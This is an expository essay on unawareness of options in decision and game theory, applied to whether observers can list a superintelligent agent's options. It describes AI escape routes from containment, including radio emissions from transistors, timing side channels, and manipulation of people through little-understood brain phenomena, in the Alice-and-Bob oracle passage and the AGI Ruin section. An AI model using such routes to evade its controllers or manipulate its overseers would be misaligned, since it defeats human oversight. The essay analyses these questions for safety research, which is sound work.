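4. The liquid passes through a narrow valve, its pressure and temperature drop, and it returns to the indoor coil.

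A blueprint gives the shape and material of every part, but not the physical laws that make the parts work. The householder has only seen rooms cooled by bringing in something cold, such as river water or ice, and the drawing shows nothing cold going in. It does show a liquid that boils, but everything he has seen boil was hot. He might know that water seeping through an unglazed jar keeps the rest of the water cool, and so accept that a liquid can take heat away as it turns to vapour. But he would still need to know that the boiling point depends on pressure and that compression heats a vapour, and he would have no idea what the electric wires were for. Even if he had drawn the exact design by chance, he would have no more reason to build it than any other arrangement of pipes.

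If someone ran the machine for an hour, he would feel the cold air and know that it works, even without learning why. In Yudkowsky's version of the example, nobody runs the machine or explains it. Outside the thought experiment, a trial is often the best evidence available, but it helps only if the effects appear quickly and people can undo the bad ones.

The householder might also judge the machine by its builder. If a stranger who had already solved several of the village's problems spent a month building it, the villagers could infer that it probably did something useful to him. The chess spectator reasoned the same way when she concluded that Deep Blue's queen sacrifice was sound, but she knew that Deep Blue was trying to win. The villagers would have to know what the stranger wanted before they could guess whether his machine would cool the house or fill it with smoke.

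*AGI Ruin*, MIRI's essay, extends the example to human minds. It notes that people understand the brain very poorly and that the brain produces phenomena such as optical illusions, hypnosis and the afterimages left by strong light. An agent that knew more about such effects might influence people in ways they would not recognise even if they saw the plan. The warehouse manager's 100-token message could in principle work like this. But afterimages require strong light, and none of these phenomena shows that a short text can make a careful person do something harmful. They are good evidence that the brain can respond in unexpected ways, but weaker evidence that an agent limited to sending messages could produce any particular response.

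### How the worst-case bound fails

An observer with a complete list could limit the possible loss without predicting the choice. The customer in the contract dispute faced four courses of action that would cost 2, 3, 5 and 8 units, so a reserve of 8 was enough. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the supplier's lawyers find a fifth, unlisted course that would cost 100 units.

If the supplier takes the listed course with the largest loss in the other 95% of cases, the customer's expected loss is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 100, or 12.6 units. If the four listed courses are equally likely in those cases, the expected loss is 0.95 × 4.5 + 0.05 × 100, or about 9.3 units. Both averages exceed the old maximum of 8. The new maximum is 100, and in one case out of 20 the reserve of 8 falls 92 units short.

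Measures against the listed courses still help. If the customer pays to cut the 8-unit loss to 4, the worst listed loss becomes 5 and the highest expected loss falls from 12.6 to 9.75. But the measure does not reduce the possible 100-unit loss from an unlisted course.

The customer also can't do these sums, because a list of four items doesn't include the fifth course's 5% probability or its loss of 100 units. If that loss were 1,000 units instead, the highest expected loss would be 57.6, of which 50 would come from an option that nobody had thought of. It is hard to decide how much probability to set aside for such options, and even a good answer would leave the size of their losses unknown.

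A limit that doesn't depend on listing the options can partly solve this problem. Suppose the contract caps all claims at 20 units and the courts reliably enforce the cap. Then no claim under the contract can cost the customer more than 20, however ingenious the supplier's lawyers are, and the highest expected loss falls to 8.6. The cap doesn't limit harm caused in other ways, such as the supplier persuading the customer's other suppliers to leave.

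In the real world, such limits are often hard to find. Arbital's *Rich domain* defines a rich domain partly as one whose known mechanics don't easily let us place absolute bounds on what can happen. Arbital also notes that, under strong uncontainability, we may be unable to set a low upper limit on how well an agent could succeed. Its example is people in the tenth century trying to set a limit on the technology of the twentieth. A householder who relied on his own list of options might have concluded that nobody could make a room colder in summer than the coldest water or ice within reach, but a modern cold store can easily be colder than that.

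### "Something else" and other coarse descriptions

The tenant could have added "something else" to his list as a fourth item. That would have covered the rod through the letterbox and every other trick. Adding this *residual option* makes any list formally complete, in the sense that whatever an agent does falls under one of its items.

Philosophers disagree about whether such entries are legitimate. De Canson writes in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that many believe standard Bayesian theory can't represent someone becoming aware of a new possibility, because it would have to use "catch-all" propositions, which they regard as defective. She defends the standard theory, arguing that a person who becomes aware of something new has become better at telling possibilities apart. In a sense, the tenant would have had the letterbox trick in mind all along, but lumped together with the other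 possibilities he couldn't tell apart from it.

That may describe his beliefs well, but it wouldn't have helped him prepare. He had no reason to fit a guard behind the letterbox until he could distinguish the rod from the other possibilities under "something else". The residual entry doesn't specify a causal route, so it is only a placeholder for the missing options.

Other descriptions are coarse but not this empty. "Someone gets in without a key" covers a picked lock, a broken pane, the rod, and methods that no tenant has heard of. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe that people don't control which possibilities they are aware of, so becoming aware of a new one always takes them by surprise. Their general advice for coping with uncertainty is to account for the ways the world might be in at least as much detail as our purposes require.

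A coarse description of an agent's options is enough to prepare for them if one precaution works against everything the description covers, including options nobody can name. For example, a tenant who keeps her jewellery in a bank protects it from anyone who gets into her flat, however they get in, while a stronger lock would protect it only from people who attack the lock.

We can test "moves heat out of the house" in the same way. Suppose a tenth-century brewer rents a room in the house and his vat will spoil if it gets cold. He can check the vat every hour and add wood to a fire beside it when it cools. This works whether the house is cooled by river water, ice or, up to a point, an air conditioner, so he doesn't need to know what a compressor is. But he can't tell from the description how *fast* the heat will leave. A fire that replaces the heat lost to a stream may be too small to offset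 a large machine, so his precaution also depends on a limit on the rate of cooling, which he has no good way of estimating.

The description is nearly useless if he wants to prevent the cooling instead of offsetting it, because he can't tell from it whether to block the stream, bar the door or cut a wire. It also leaves out some ways of cooling a house, such as an awning, which keeps heat from coming in but doesn't move any out. "Makes the house cooler" would cover every method, but only because it restates the result he is afraid of.

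According to Arbital, a superintelligence's creativity can be expected to go "outside all but the most abstract boxes we imagine", so only the broadest descriptions of its options will hold up. But a description that is too coarse can leave out the option that matters. Rong and colleagues point out that a driver can take a gentle bend with roughly timed movements of the wheel, but drifting round a sharp corner requires turning it at precise moments. If a model of the car divides time too coarsely, its list of actions won't include drifting.

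Some disagreements about superintelligence may depend on how coarsely people describe its actions. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a superintelligence asked to improve paperclip production would probably give familiar advice, such as investing in good equipment and choosing cheap, effective metals, and would not come up with "unrecognizable magic". That could well be right, but "invest in good equipment" also describes buying an air conditioner in the tenth century. A factory owner could use the prediction to set a budget, but an engineer deciding whether the new equipment was safe to switch on would need to know how it worked.

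## Formal models of missing options

Researchers who study *unawareness*, which means not having a possibility in mind at all, mostly think that ordinary probability theory can't describe it. The tenant who never thought of the letterbox trick certainly didn't expect it, but in their view that isn't the same as giving it a probability of zero. Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have built models that try to describe unawareness better.

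### Why a probability of zero is not unawareness

In *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) point out that an uninformative remark can change someone's decision if it mentions a possibility they were unaware of. Suppose a neighbour had told the tenant that a thief might or might not open his door through the letterbox. The remark is true whatever thieves do, so it gives him no information about them. If he had already considered the trick and given it a probability of zero, he would have no new reason to act. But if he had never thought of it, he might buy a guard for the letterbox.

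The same test helps separate the two kinds of surprise. A taxi passenger who knows all three bridges learns nothing from hearing that the driver might or might not take the northern one. A similar remark would not have helped the woman who posted a photograph of blue sky either, because she had already considered and dismissed the idea that someone might identify the country.

Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Under risk, a person can list the relevant possibilities and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, she can still list them but has trouble assigning probabilities. Under unawareness, her list is incomplete.

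The difference between being unaware of an event and giving it a probability of zero affects what people do. Short contracts have an advantage because the parties can foresee the next year more easily than the next twenty. But if they gave every unforeseen distant event a probability of zero, they would see no harm in leaving those events out of a long contract, and so would not see this advantage. Unawareness doesn't always matter, though. Commuters never think of most of the things that could delay them, but as Dekel and colleagues note, a commuter with a good estimate of how long each route takes can choose well without listing the causes of delay.

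### What Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved

In the standard model of knowledge, an analyst lists the possible *states* of the world. Each state describes everything relevant, including what the person in the model knows. An *event* is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. In each state, the person considers certain states possible, and she knows that an event has happened if it happens in every state she considers possible.

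Many versions of this model assume that a person who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't know it. This assumption holds for a basketball fan who can't remember how Vancouver did against Sacramento, since she can go through every pair of teams and notice what she has forgotten. It fails if she has never considered that the league might set up a team in Toulouse, because she doesn't know whether it will and isn't aware that she doesn't know.

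The economist John Geanakoplos tried to model unawareness by dropping this assumption. In his example, a scientist runs a routine experiment. If the ozone layer is disintegrating, she gets a strange result and discovers the problem. If it isn't, she gets the usual result and the possibility never occurs to her. In his model, she considers only disintegration possible when the layer is disintegrating, but considers both states possible when it isn't. In the second case, she doesn't know that the layer is disintegrating and doesn't know that she doesn't know. Dekel and colleagues find this puzzling, because she considers a state possible that she has supposedly never thought of.

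A theorem that they published the same year shows that the difficulty is general. It makes three assumptions about unawareness, for which Schipper gives the usual names:

- *Plausibility*: if a person is unaware of an event, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- *KU-introspection*: she never knows that she is unaware of that particular event, although she may know that she is unaware of something.
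- *AU-reflection*: if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The theorem combines these three assumptions with either of two conditions on knowledge. *Necessitation* means that a person knows anything that is true in every state. *Monotonicity* means that if she knows an event, she also knows any event that must happen whenever the first does. The three assumptions imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything if necessitation holds, and that anyone unaware of even one event knows nothing if monotonicity holds.

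The tenant can illustrate the proof for necessitation.

1. Suppose he is unaware of the letterbox trick. By AU-reflection, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.
2. By plausibility, he therefore doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of the trick.
3. By KU-introspection, there is no state in which he knows that he is unaware of the trick. The sentence "he doesn't know that he is unaware of the trick" is therefore true in every state.
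4. By necessitation, he knows that sentence. This contradicts step 2, so he can't have been unaware of the trick.

K(E) is the set of states in which he knows the event E, U(E) is the set in which he is unaware of it, ¬ means "not", and Ω is the set of all states. Then U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω), and necessitation makes ¬K(Ω) empty. Under monotonicity, ¬K(Ω) need not be empty, but every event is part of Ω, so a person who doesn't know Ω can't know any event.

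Dekel and colleagues explain the result by pointing out that the states in these models are both the analyst's and the person's descriptions of how the world might be. Someone who is unaware of a possibility should have less complete descriptions than the analyst, but a standard model has only one set of states.

Papers disagree about what follows from the proof. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) concludes that standard models can't represent unawareness in any interesting way. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, reply that the theorem does not establish this. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models may fail for one but have no evident trouble with the other two. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) offers a different definition of knowledge that leaves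 room for unawareness within the standard model. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) observes that the theorems apply well beyond models with states, so replacing the states with something else wouldn't help if the same assumptions still held.

Necessitation looks like the weakest assumption in the tenant's case. It requires him to know a sentence about a trick he has never thought of, just because the sentence is always true. In a model with a single set of states, that sentence is the same event as "the door is locked or it isn't", because both are true in every state. A better model would have to represent them as different events.

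### Several spaces instead of one

Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper proposed such a model in 2006. It has several sets of states, called *spaces*, some of which can express more than others. Schipper's survey explains it with the sale of a firm whose shares are currently worth $100 each. The owner knows about a possible lawsuit that would lower the value of each share by $20, and the buyer about a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the possibility the other knows about, and each knows that the other hasn't thought of theirs.

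| What the space can express | Possible values of a share | Who reasons in it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | $80, $100, $100, $120 | The analyst |
| Lawsuit only | $80, $100 | The owner |
| Innovation only | $100, $120 | The buyer |
| Neither | $100 | Each party, as the other imagines them |

Each state in a richer space corresponds to a less detailed state in each of the poorer spaces below it. Whatever the true state is, the owner reasons in the space that describes only whether there is a lawsuit. He considers both states in that space possible, so he doesn't know whether anyone will sue.

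Suppose the buyer offers $100 a share. Both are happy to trade, because the owner thinks a share is worth at most $100 and the buyer thinks it is worth at least that. Each can see that the other's list is missing something, but not that their own is. The offer shouldn't make the owner suspicious, because he thinks the buyer sees an ordinary firm worth $100 a share.

The model avoids the theorem's conclusion by redefining "not" so that an event and its negation both exist only in spaces that can express them. "The owner doesn't know that he is unaware of the innovation" is true in every state where it can be expressed, but it can't be expressed in the owner's own space. It is therefore no longer the same event as "there will be a lawsuit or there won't", and he can know the second without knowing the first.

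Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern took another approach in 1988. They kept one set of states and attached to each state a list of the sentences that a person has in mind. Their model allows knowledge that the person isn't aware of having, which Schipper finds hard to interpret. He compares it to saying that Isaac Newton knew the theory of relativity but wasn't aware of it. Jing Li's models start instead from a list of yes-or-no questions, and a person is unaware of whatever she can't ask about.

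### A move that one player has missed

In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Halpern and Rêgo (2007) study games in which a player may not know all the moves, including an opponent's. In their simplest example, player A can play "down", which ends the game, or "across", which gives player B a turn. B can then play down or across.

| Moves | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A plays down | 1 | 1 |
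| A plays across, B plays across | 0 | 2 |
| A plays across, B plays down | 2 | 3 |

If A knows all the moves, A expects B to play down because B prefers 3 to 2, so A plays across and gets 2. If A doesn't know that B can play down, A expects to get 0 by playing across, so A plays down and gets 1. A reasons correctly about the game as A understands it, but both players end up worse off.

A missing option can also make a player too bold. Suppose we swap the two payoffs A can get after playing across, so that A gets 2 if B plays across and 0 if B plays down. If A knew all the moves, A would play down and get 1. If A didn't know that B could play down, A would play across, expecting 2, and get 0.

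Believing that another player may be unaware of an option can have the same effect as that player's actual unawareness. Suppose both players in the original game know every move, but A thinks there is a probability *p* that B doesn't know that playing down is an option. A then expects to get 2(1 − *p*) from playing across and 1 from playing down. If *p* is greater than one half, A plays down and both players get 1, whereas playing across would have given A 2 and B 3.

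Halpern and Rêgo describe such situations with a collection of games. One is the real game, as seen by a modeller who knows everything, and the others are the games the players might believe they are playing. A player can't plan in advance for discovering a move she has never thought of, so they replace the usual single strategy with a separate *local strategy* for each game she might believe she is playing. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which every local strategy is a best reply within the game the player believes she is playing.

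### The virtual move

So far, A has not suspected that anything was missing. But people often suspect that their lists have gaps, which researchers call *awareness of unawareness*. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a country at war that believes its enemy may have new technology it can't imagine. The country might seek peace for that reason. Someone might also put off a decision in case she learns of more moves.

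They represent such a suspicion by adding a *virtual move* to a player's picture of the game. It stands for a move that the player can't describe but believes someone can make. A player who has no idea what would happen after the move can guess the payoffs. The virtual move is then, in effect, the residual option "something else" with a guessed payoff.

Suppose A doesn't know that B can play down but adds a virtual move for B after across. A guesses that this move would give B 3, so A expects B to choose it over playing across, which gives B 2. A's best choice then depends only on the payoff A guesses it would get from the virtual move. If A guesses 2, A will play across and do as well as someone who knew about B's real move. If A guesses one half, A will play down, as it would have without suspecting another move. A player can also be wrong in suspecting that a move exists.

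Halpern and Rêgo compare virtual moves to how chess programs work. A program follows the possible moves to a certain depth and then estimates the value of the position, because it can't follow every game to the end. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that "unaware" can also mean "unable to compute". On this reading, chess players are unaware of many consequences of moves they know are legal.

This blurs the line between unpredicted choices and missing options, and the test with the uninformative remark doesn't separate them cleanly here. A player short of time could benefit from hearing that her opponent might or might not sacrifice the queen, even though the sacrifice was always on her list of legal moves. She knew the rule that allowed it but hadn't worked out where it could lead.

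The two cases still differ in practice, because a virtual move in logical chess can at worst lose a player the game, while the country at war has no comparable limit on the harm its enemy's unknown technology could do.

### How long to keep searching

Someone who suspects that options are missing can also search for them. Halpern and colleagues include a special *explore* action in their model of Markov decision processes with unawareness. It leaves the state of the world unchanged but may reveal a new useful action. In chess, exploring means thinking, which takes time.

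Their main theorem depends on how likely each search is to succeed. Let D(1, *t*) be the chance that search number *t* finds the one missing action after all the earlier searches have failed. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each part of the surface she rules out. Someone looking for a proof may become less hopeful with each failure, because there may be no proof. If someone tests possibilities at random from a fixed collection, the chance stays the same.

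Halpern and colleagues give an example in which the chance falls quickly. A decision-maker knows one action, which we can say earns her 10 units a turn. She also knows that exactly one other action exists and that it would earn her 20, but she doesn't know what it is. Her chance of finding it on search *t* is 1/(*t* + 1)², so it is 1/4 on the first search, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The probability that she still hasn't found it after *t* searches is

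(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(*t* + 1)²) = (*t* + 2) / (2(*t* + 1)).

This is 0.75 after one search and 0.505 after 100. However long she searches, she has less than an even chance of finding the better action, so her expected reward can't exceed 15 units a turn. The table compares her with two other searchers by the probability that each still hasn't found the missing action.

| Searches | Chance falls as 1/(*t* + 1)² | Chance falls as 1/(*t* + 1) | Chance stays at 0.05 |
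|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.091 | 0.599 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | Less than 10⁻²² |

The searcher with a constant chance of 0.05 is still slightly behind the first searcher after 12 searches. She is ahead from the 13th search on, and she will almost certainly find the action eventually.

What matters is whether the chances have a finite sum. For the first searcher, they add up to only about 0.645, however many times she searches. The theorem covers cases in which every chance is below 1, the sum is finite and the missing actions could pay more than the known ones. In such cases, no method can guarantee a reward within some fixed distance of the best possible. This holds even if the decision-maker knows every state, the number of actions and the highest reward available. (If there is only one state and several actions are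 missing, the chances of finding any of them must have a finite sum.)

Halpern and colleagues show that if the chances of finding a missing action on each search add up to infinity, their URMAX algorithm will learn to act almost as well as possible, without being told how many actions are missing. This works because the probability of still missing the action is at most *e* to the power of minus the sum of the chances so far. That probability is below 1% once the chances add up to slightly more than 4.6, which takes 93 searches at a constant chance of 0.05.

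How quickly the sum grows also matters. Rong and colleagues state that a decision-maker can learn to act almost optimally in polynomial time, a common standard for manageable computation, only if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of searches. With the chances in the middle column of the table, the sum grows just fast enough. If it grows much more slowly, the decision-maker may be certain to succeed eventually but take exponentially long.

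A constant chance of success can still be too small to be useful. Suppose exactly one of the 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹ possible messages of 100 tokens would achieve some aim, and someone tests messages at random. Her chance of success is the same on every test, so the chances sum to infinity and she would eventually find the message. But she would need about 5.5 × 10⁴⁶⁹ tests to have an even chance of finding it.

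The theorem is about an agent finding its own useful actions. Applying it to an observer who lists another agent's options is an interpretation, and the cases differ in two important ways. A robot that discovers a new way of walking can test it, in simulation if necessary, but an observer often can't test another agent's options. She may not even recognise one when she sees it, just as the medieval householder failed to recognise the air conditioner. The theorem also assumes that the set of actions is fixed, while a more capable agent may gain options as it learns. Both differences seem to make the observer's task harder, so a finite sum is discouraging for her and an infinite sum is only weakly reassuring.

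### Revising beliefs when the list grows

When a search succeeds, the searcher must fit the new option into what she already believes. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called *reverse Bayesianism*. When a person becomes aware of something new, the probabilities of the old possibilities may all fall, but their ratios to one another stay the same.

Suppose the customer in the contract dispute assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to the supplier's four courses of action. She then learns of a fifth and assigns it 20%. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the other four fall to 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%, so she still considers the first course four times as likely as the fourth.

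The rule doesn't determine whether she should give the fifth course 2%, 20% or 60%. It also seems wrong in some cases. If the new course is a cheaper way for the supplier to do what the fourth course would have done, most of its probability should come from the fourth. Keeping the ratios fixed makes sense only if the discovery gives her no evidence about how likely the old possibilities are relative to one another.

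Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, consider a program that learns from rewards and reaches a state it has no record of, so it has no estimate of that state's value. Their method starts with the average value of the known states and corrects this estimate with experience. They prove that, as the program plays more episodes, its average loss per episode compared with always acting optimally shrinks towards zero.

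The proof depends on some generous assumptions. Zhu and colleagues assume a "homeland condition", under which unknown states are, with high probability, no more valuable than the average known one. They also assume that every action has some chance of leading to every state, so the program will probably have found all the states within the first 100 of 10,000 episodes. The program returns to its starting point after each episode, so no discovery can trap it permanently. Unknown states add a term to the bound on its losses, and this term is larger than the main one unless the program has at least as many actions as the number of states multiplied by the number of steps in an episode. With 100 states and 10 steps, it would need at least 1,000 actions.

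This program knows all its actions but not every state they can lead to. It resembles an observer who can list every message a system might send but not what the messages would cause. The homeland condition would do little to reassure such an observer, because it makes unusually good unknown states unlikely, and she would want to know that no unknown state is unusually bad.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) is also about the consequences of actions. One of its examples is a story about a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. In the model, the snake population is 1 if the governor does nothing, and he values that outcome at −2. He expects the bounty to reduce the population to 0, which he values at −1 after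 including the cost of the bounty. Because he hasn't thought of breeding, he doesn't foresee that the population will rise to 2 and the value will fall to −5.

The governor believes a rise in snakes is impossible, so when it happens he can't update his beliefs in the usual way. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø therefore specify in advance what he will believe after each observation he considers impossible. In this case, he adopts the correct model and withdraws the bounty. They interpret these fallback beliefs as the analyst's description of how he will behave, since he doesn't consciously hold them beforehand.

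Other people never get the evidence that would correct them. In a second example, a fictional tribe prays every morning because its members believe the sun would otherwise not rise. They never miss a day, and every sunrise confirms their belief. An incomplete list of options can go uncorrected in the same way if the people relying on it never do anything that would reveal a missing option.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø consider someone who suspects that her beliefs are incomplete. She assigns each action a probability ξ of leading to a surprise, and assigns every surprise the same value *v*\*. The value of an action is then ξ*v*\* plus (1 − ξ) times the value she would otherwise expect.

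Suppose the governor has to make a single decision and thinks that only the bounty could surprise him. If he guesses that a surprise would be worth −5, the bounty is worth −1 − 4ξ to him, where ξ is the chance he assigns to a surprise. He should then leave the snakes alone if ξ is above 25%. If he guesses −20 instead, the threshold falls to about 5%. He can make the right decision without ever thinking of people breeding cobras, but only if his guesses about the chance and value of a surprise are good enough.

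### What the models take as given

None of these models produces the missing information by itself. In the model of the firm's sale, an analyst who knows about both the lawsuit and the innovation has to write down the richest space. In Halpern and Rêgo's games, A has to guess the payoff of the virtual move. Zhu and colleagues assume that unknown states are probably no better than average, and the governor has to supply both the chance and the value of a surprise.

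The discovery theorem also takes the chances of success as given. Halpern and colleagues describe D as the decision-maker's subjective probability, and URMAX needs it as an input. Unless she can estimate D from records of past discoveries, she may have little basis for choosing one set of probabilities over another.

That choice can matter more than the search itself. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that her list is complete and that one option is missing, then searches 100 times and finds nothing. If each search had a 5% chance of finding a missing option, the probability that one is missing falls to about 0.6%. If search *t* had a chance of 1/(*t* + 1)², the probability is still about 34%, and no number of further failures would bring it below one third. She therefore needs to know something about the domain she is searching to decide how much her failures should reassure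 her.

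## Which features of a domain predict missing options

Yudkowsky thinks an agent probably becomes harder to contain as its domain becomes richer. He calls a domain *rich*, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its search space is "too large and irregular" for us to find all the best strategies and its known mechanics "do not permit us to easily place absolute bounds" on what can happen or which goals an agent can reach.

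The first condition is about strategies, so a domain can meet it even if people can list every option, as they can in logical go. The second condition combines two kinds of bound, and go clearly has only one of them. The rules limit what can happen, since no series of moves can put a stone outside the board, but they give no easy limit on what a player can achieve. For example, a weaker player can start with extra stones to make the game even, and nobody knows how many a top professional would need against perfect play.

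Neither condition refers to missing options, so an observer can't tell directly from the definition whether her list is likely to have gaps. Yudkowsky also ranks seven domains from narrow to rich: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world. Size can't explain this order, because he ranks real-world tic-tac-toe, which has nine squares, above logical go.

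The order is also puzzling because a real game of tic-tac-toe includes a human opponent, so it ought to be at least as rich a domain as the human brain. Perhaps he was ranking the domains by how much of each an agent would normally have to deal with.

### Six criteria

The size of a search space is a poor guide to whether an agent will surprise us unless the space is also irregular. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Ten heaps of up to a million counters have about 10⁶⁰ possible positions. But a person can play perfectly by hand by writing the size of each heap in binary and, whenever possible, leaving an even number of ones in every column. We can check whether a space is irregular by looking for a shortcut like this, although failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A large, irregular space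 with fixed rules produces unpredicted choices but no missing options.

The second criterion is how much the best known play could be improved. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans in virtually every domain. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that people would be at a serious disadvantage if they were far from the ceiling on many important skills. One test is whether a new player can beat the best existing ones. Logical tic-tac-toe has no room for improvement. In go, AlphaGo revealed room for improvement that professionals had not known about, and nobody knows how much is left.

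If a domain has room for improvement, a better player could surprise us, but we can't tell from that alone whether the surprise would be an option we had listed or one we hadn't. All the improvement in go came from moves that players already knew were available, while much of the improvement in cooling houses since the tenth century came from the air conditioner, which nobody at that time would have listed as an option.

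An agent may also use laws of nature that its observers don't know. We can test how well people know a domain's laws by asking them to predict the results of experiments unlike any they have done before. We can also check whether those laws follow from deeper ones that people have tested separately. Yudkowsky gives the example of chemistry, whose rules follow from the underlying behaviour of molecules. Unknown laws lead to unrecognised options, such as the air conditioner. They are also the most likely source of inexplicable options, if there are any.

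Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* emphasises a fourth criterion, how entangled the things in a domain are with the rest of the world. Someone playing a real game of chess might annoy her opponent, try to make him misremember something, or sabotage the cameras so that he seems to have cheated. She might also find another way to get what she wanted from winning. None of these options needs new science, so entanglement mainly predicts overlooked options.

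To check for entanglement, we would have to trace every route by which the domain and the rest of the world affect each other. Many of these routes are useless to an agent. Throwing a pebble on Earth very slightly changes its pull on the moon, but according to Arbital, an AI probably couldn't isolate any effect it could control. Only the routes an agent can use matter, and observers who don't know all the relevant laws may misjudge which those are.

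A record of past discoveries is more direct evidence. If people are still finding new options in a domain, there are probably more to find. The record can also suggest whether those options will seem obvious once someone points them out or make sense only after new research. It should include only new options, not new strategies, since go players keep finding new strategies without finding any new legal moves. A lack of recent discoveries can mislead, because people may have stopped looking or may have looked only in familiar places. The record is still the best basis for estimating the chance that another search will succeed, a chance that the theorem about discovering useful actions takes as given.

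The last criterion is the absence of absolute bounds. To check for a bound, we try to prove that some event can't happen and then examine every assumption in the proof. Bounds are weak evidence about whether options are missing, but they limit how much damage a missing option can do.

### Comparing domains

Logical go has a larger search space than real-world tic-tac-toe and more room to improve on known play. But people know all the laws of logical go, and nothing outside the game can affect it. In a real game of tic-tac-toe, a player can bribe the opponent or tamper with the board, and the rules don't limit the harm this can do. Yudkowsky's ranking makes sense if it gives more weight to entanglement with the outside world and the lack of a limit on harm than to the size of the search space. The same weighting makes sense for anyone worried about missing options.

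Yudkowsky also describes an imaginary machine, the *provability oracle*, whose possible effects on the world are much narrower than those in either game. People give it a theorem they chose in advance, stated in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation for mathematics. The oracle sends a proof to a simple verifier, which prints 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the equipment.

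People would see one of two digits, but they might be unable to predict which. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* describes a similar oracle that says whether a statement is provable in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. We could ask it whether there is a proof that a given program eventually stops, so it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This means no program could predict all of the oracle's answers, even though each is either yes or no.

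Yudkowsky arrives at the provability oracle through an imagined argument between Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do more. She suggests putting it in a sealed chamber on the moon with a single radio link. He replies that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in its transistors. She proposes not telling it about humans, and he says it could deduce a lot from its own code. When she limits the answer to a few bits, he points out that the timing of the answer also carries information.

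Bob accepts that the final design might work, but complains that it is now useless. Alice then suggests letting the machine propose its own theorems. Bob objects that this would give it many ways to influence how people design later AI systems. Each of Alice's earlier designs relied on a list of the machine's connections to the world, and Bob found that each list was missing at least one. A useful machine also seems to need more of these connections than a safe one.

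Chemistry and human psychology are both connected to much of the rest of the world, but people know the laws of chemistry far better. Yudkowsky's example is that even an arbitrarily clever agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the nucleus. A chemist can therefore rule out every such reagent, including ones nobody has made yet.

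Psychologists can't use a similar argument to rule out a message that would make a careful person open a locked door. Yudkowsky argues that we should expect strong uncontainability in human psychology, because it is complicated, has many unknown pathways, and people have often discovered exploits in it that surprised them. But chemistry has a firm bound only on some outcomes. We can't use the argument about protons to work out which reagents will combine to make a new poison. Whether a domain counts as rich therefore depends partly on which outcome we are worried about.

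The table summarises which failures each criterion predicts.

| Feature of the domain | Unpredicted choice | Overlooked option | Unrecognised option | Inexplicable option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, irregular search space | Yes | Not if the rules are fixed | Not if the rules are fixed | No |
| Room above the best known play | Yes | Weakly | Weakly | No |
| Partly unknown laws | Sometimes | Weakly | Yes | Possibly |
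| Usable entanglement with the world | Sometimes | Yes | If some laws are unknown | No |
| People still discovering options | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No absolute bounds | No | No, but raises the possible cost | No, but raises the possible cost | No, but raises the possible cost |

### The uses of a screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued that in some domains nobody, however intelligent, could list every option. *The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) bases this argument on *affordances*, the uses an object offers to a person or another organism. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door shut, or be tied to a stick to spear a fish.

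They argue that a screwdriver has an indefinite number of uses, neither finite nor infinite. Nobody could have used one to short an electrical connection in 1265, and nobody knows how people will use one in the next thousand years. The uses also have no natural order, and we can't deduce one use of an object from another. For example, someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight can't infer that its corners will crack coconuts.

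Kauffman and Roli's main example is evolution. Biologists think that the swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking or rising, evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into one. Kauffman and Roli contrast this with billiards, where the edges of the table fix all the possible positions of the balls before anyone takes a shot. In evolution, they write, "we do not even know what *can* happen". They conclude that set theory can't describe how new uses appear, and that we can't assign probabilities to new uses or estimate how wrong our forecasts are.

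Their conclusion about set theory seems too strong. They argue that because nobody can prove that a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses, the rule for when two sets are equal doesn't apply. But mathematicians often work with sets whose members nobody can list. For example, the programs that run forever form a set, even though no program can list them all.

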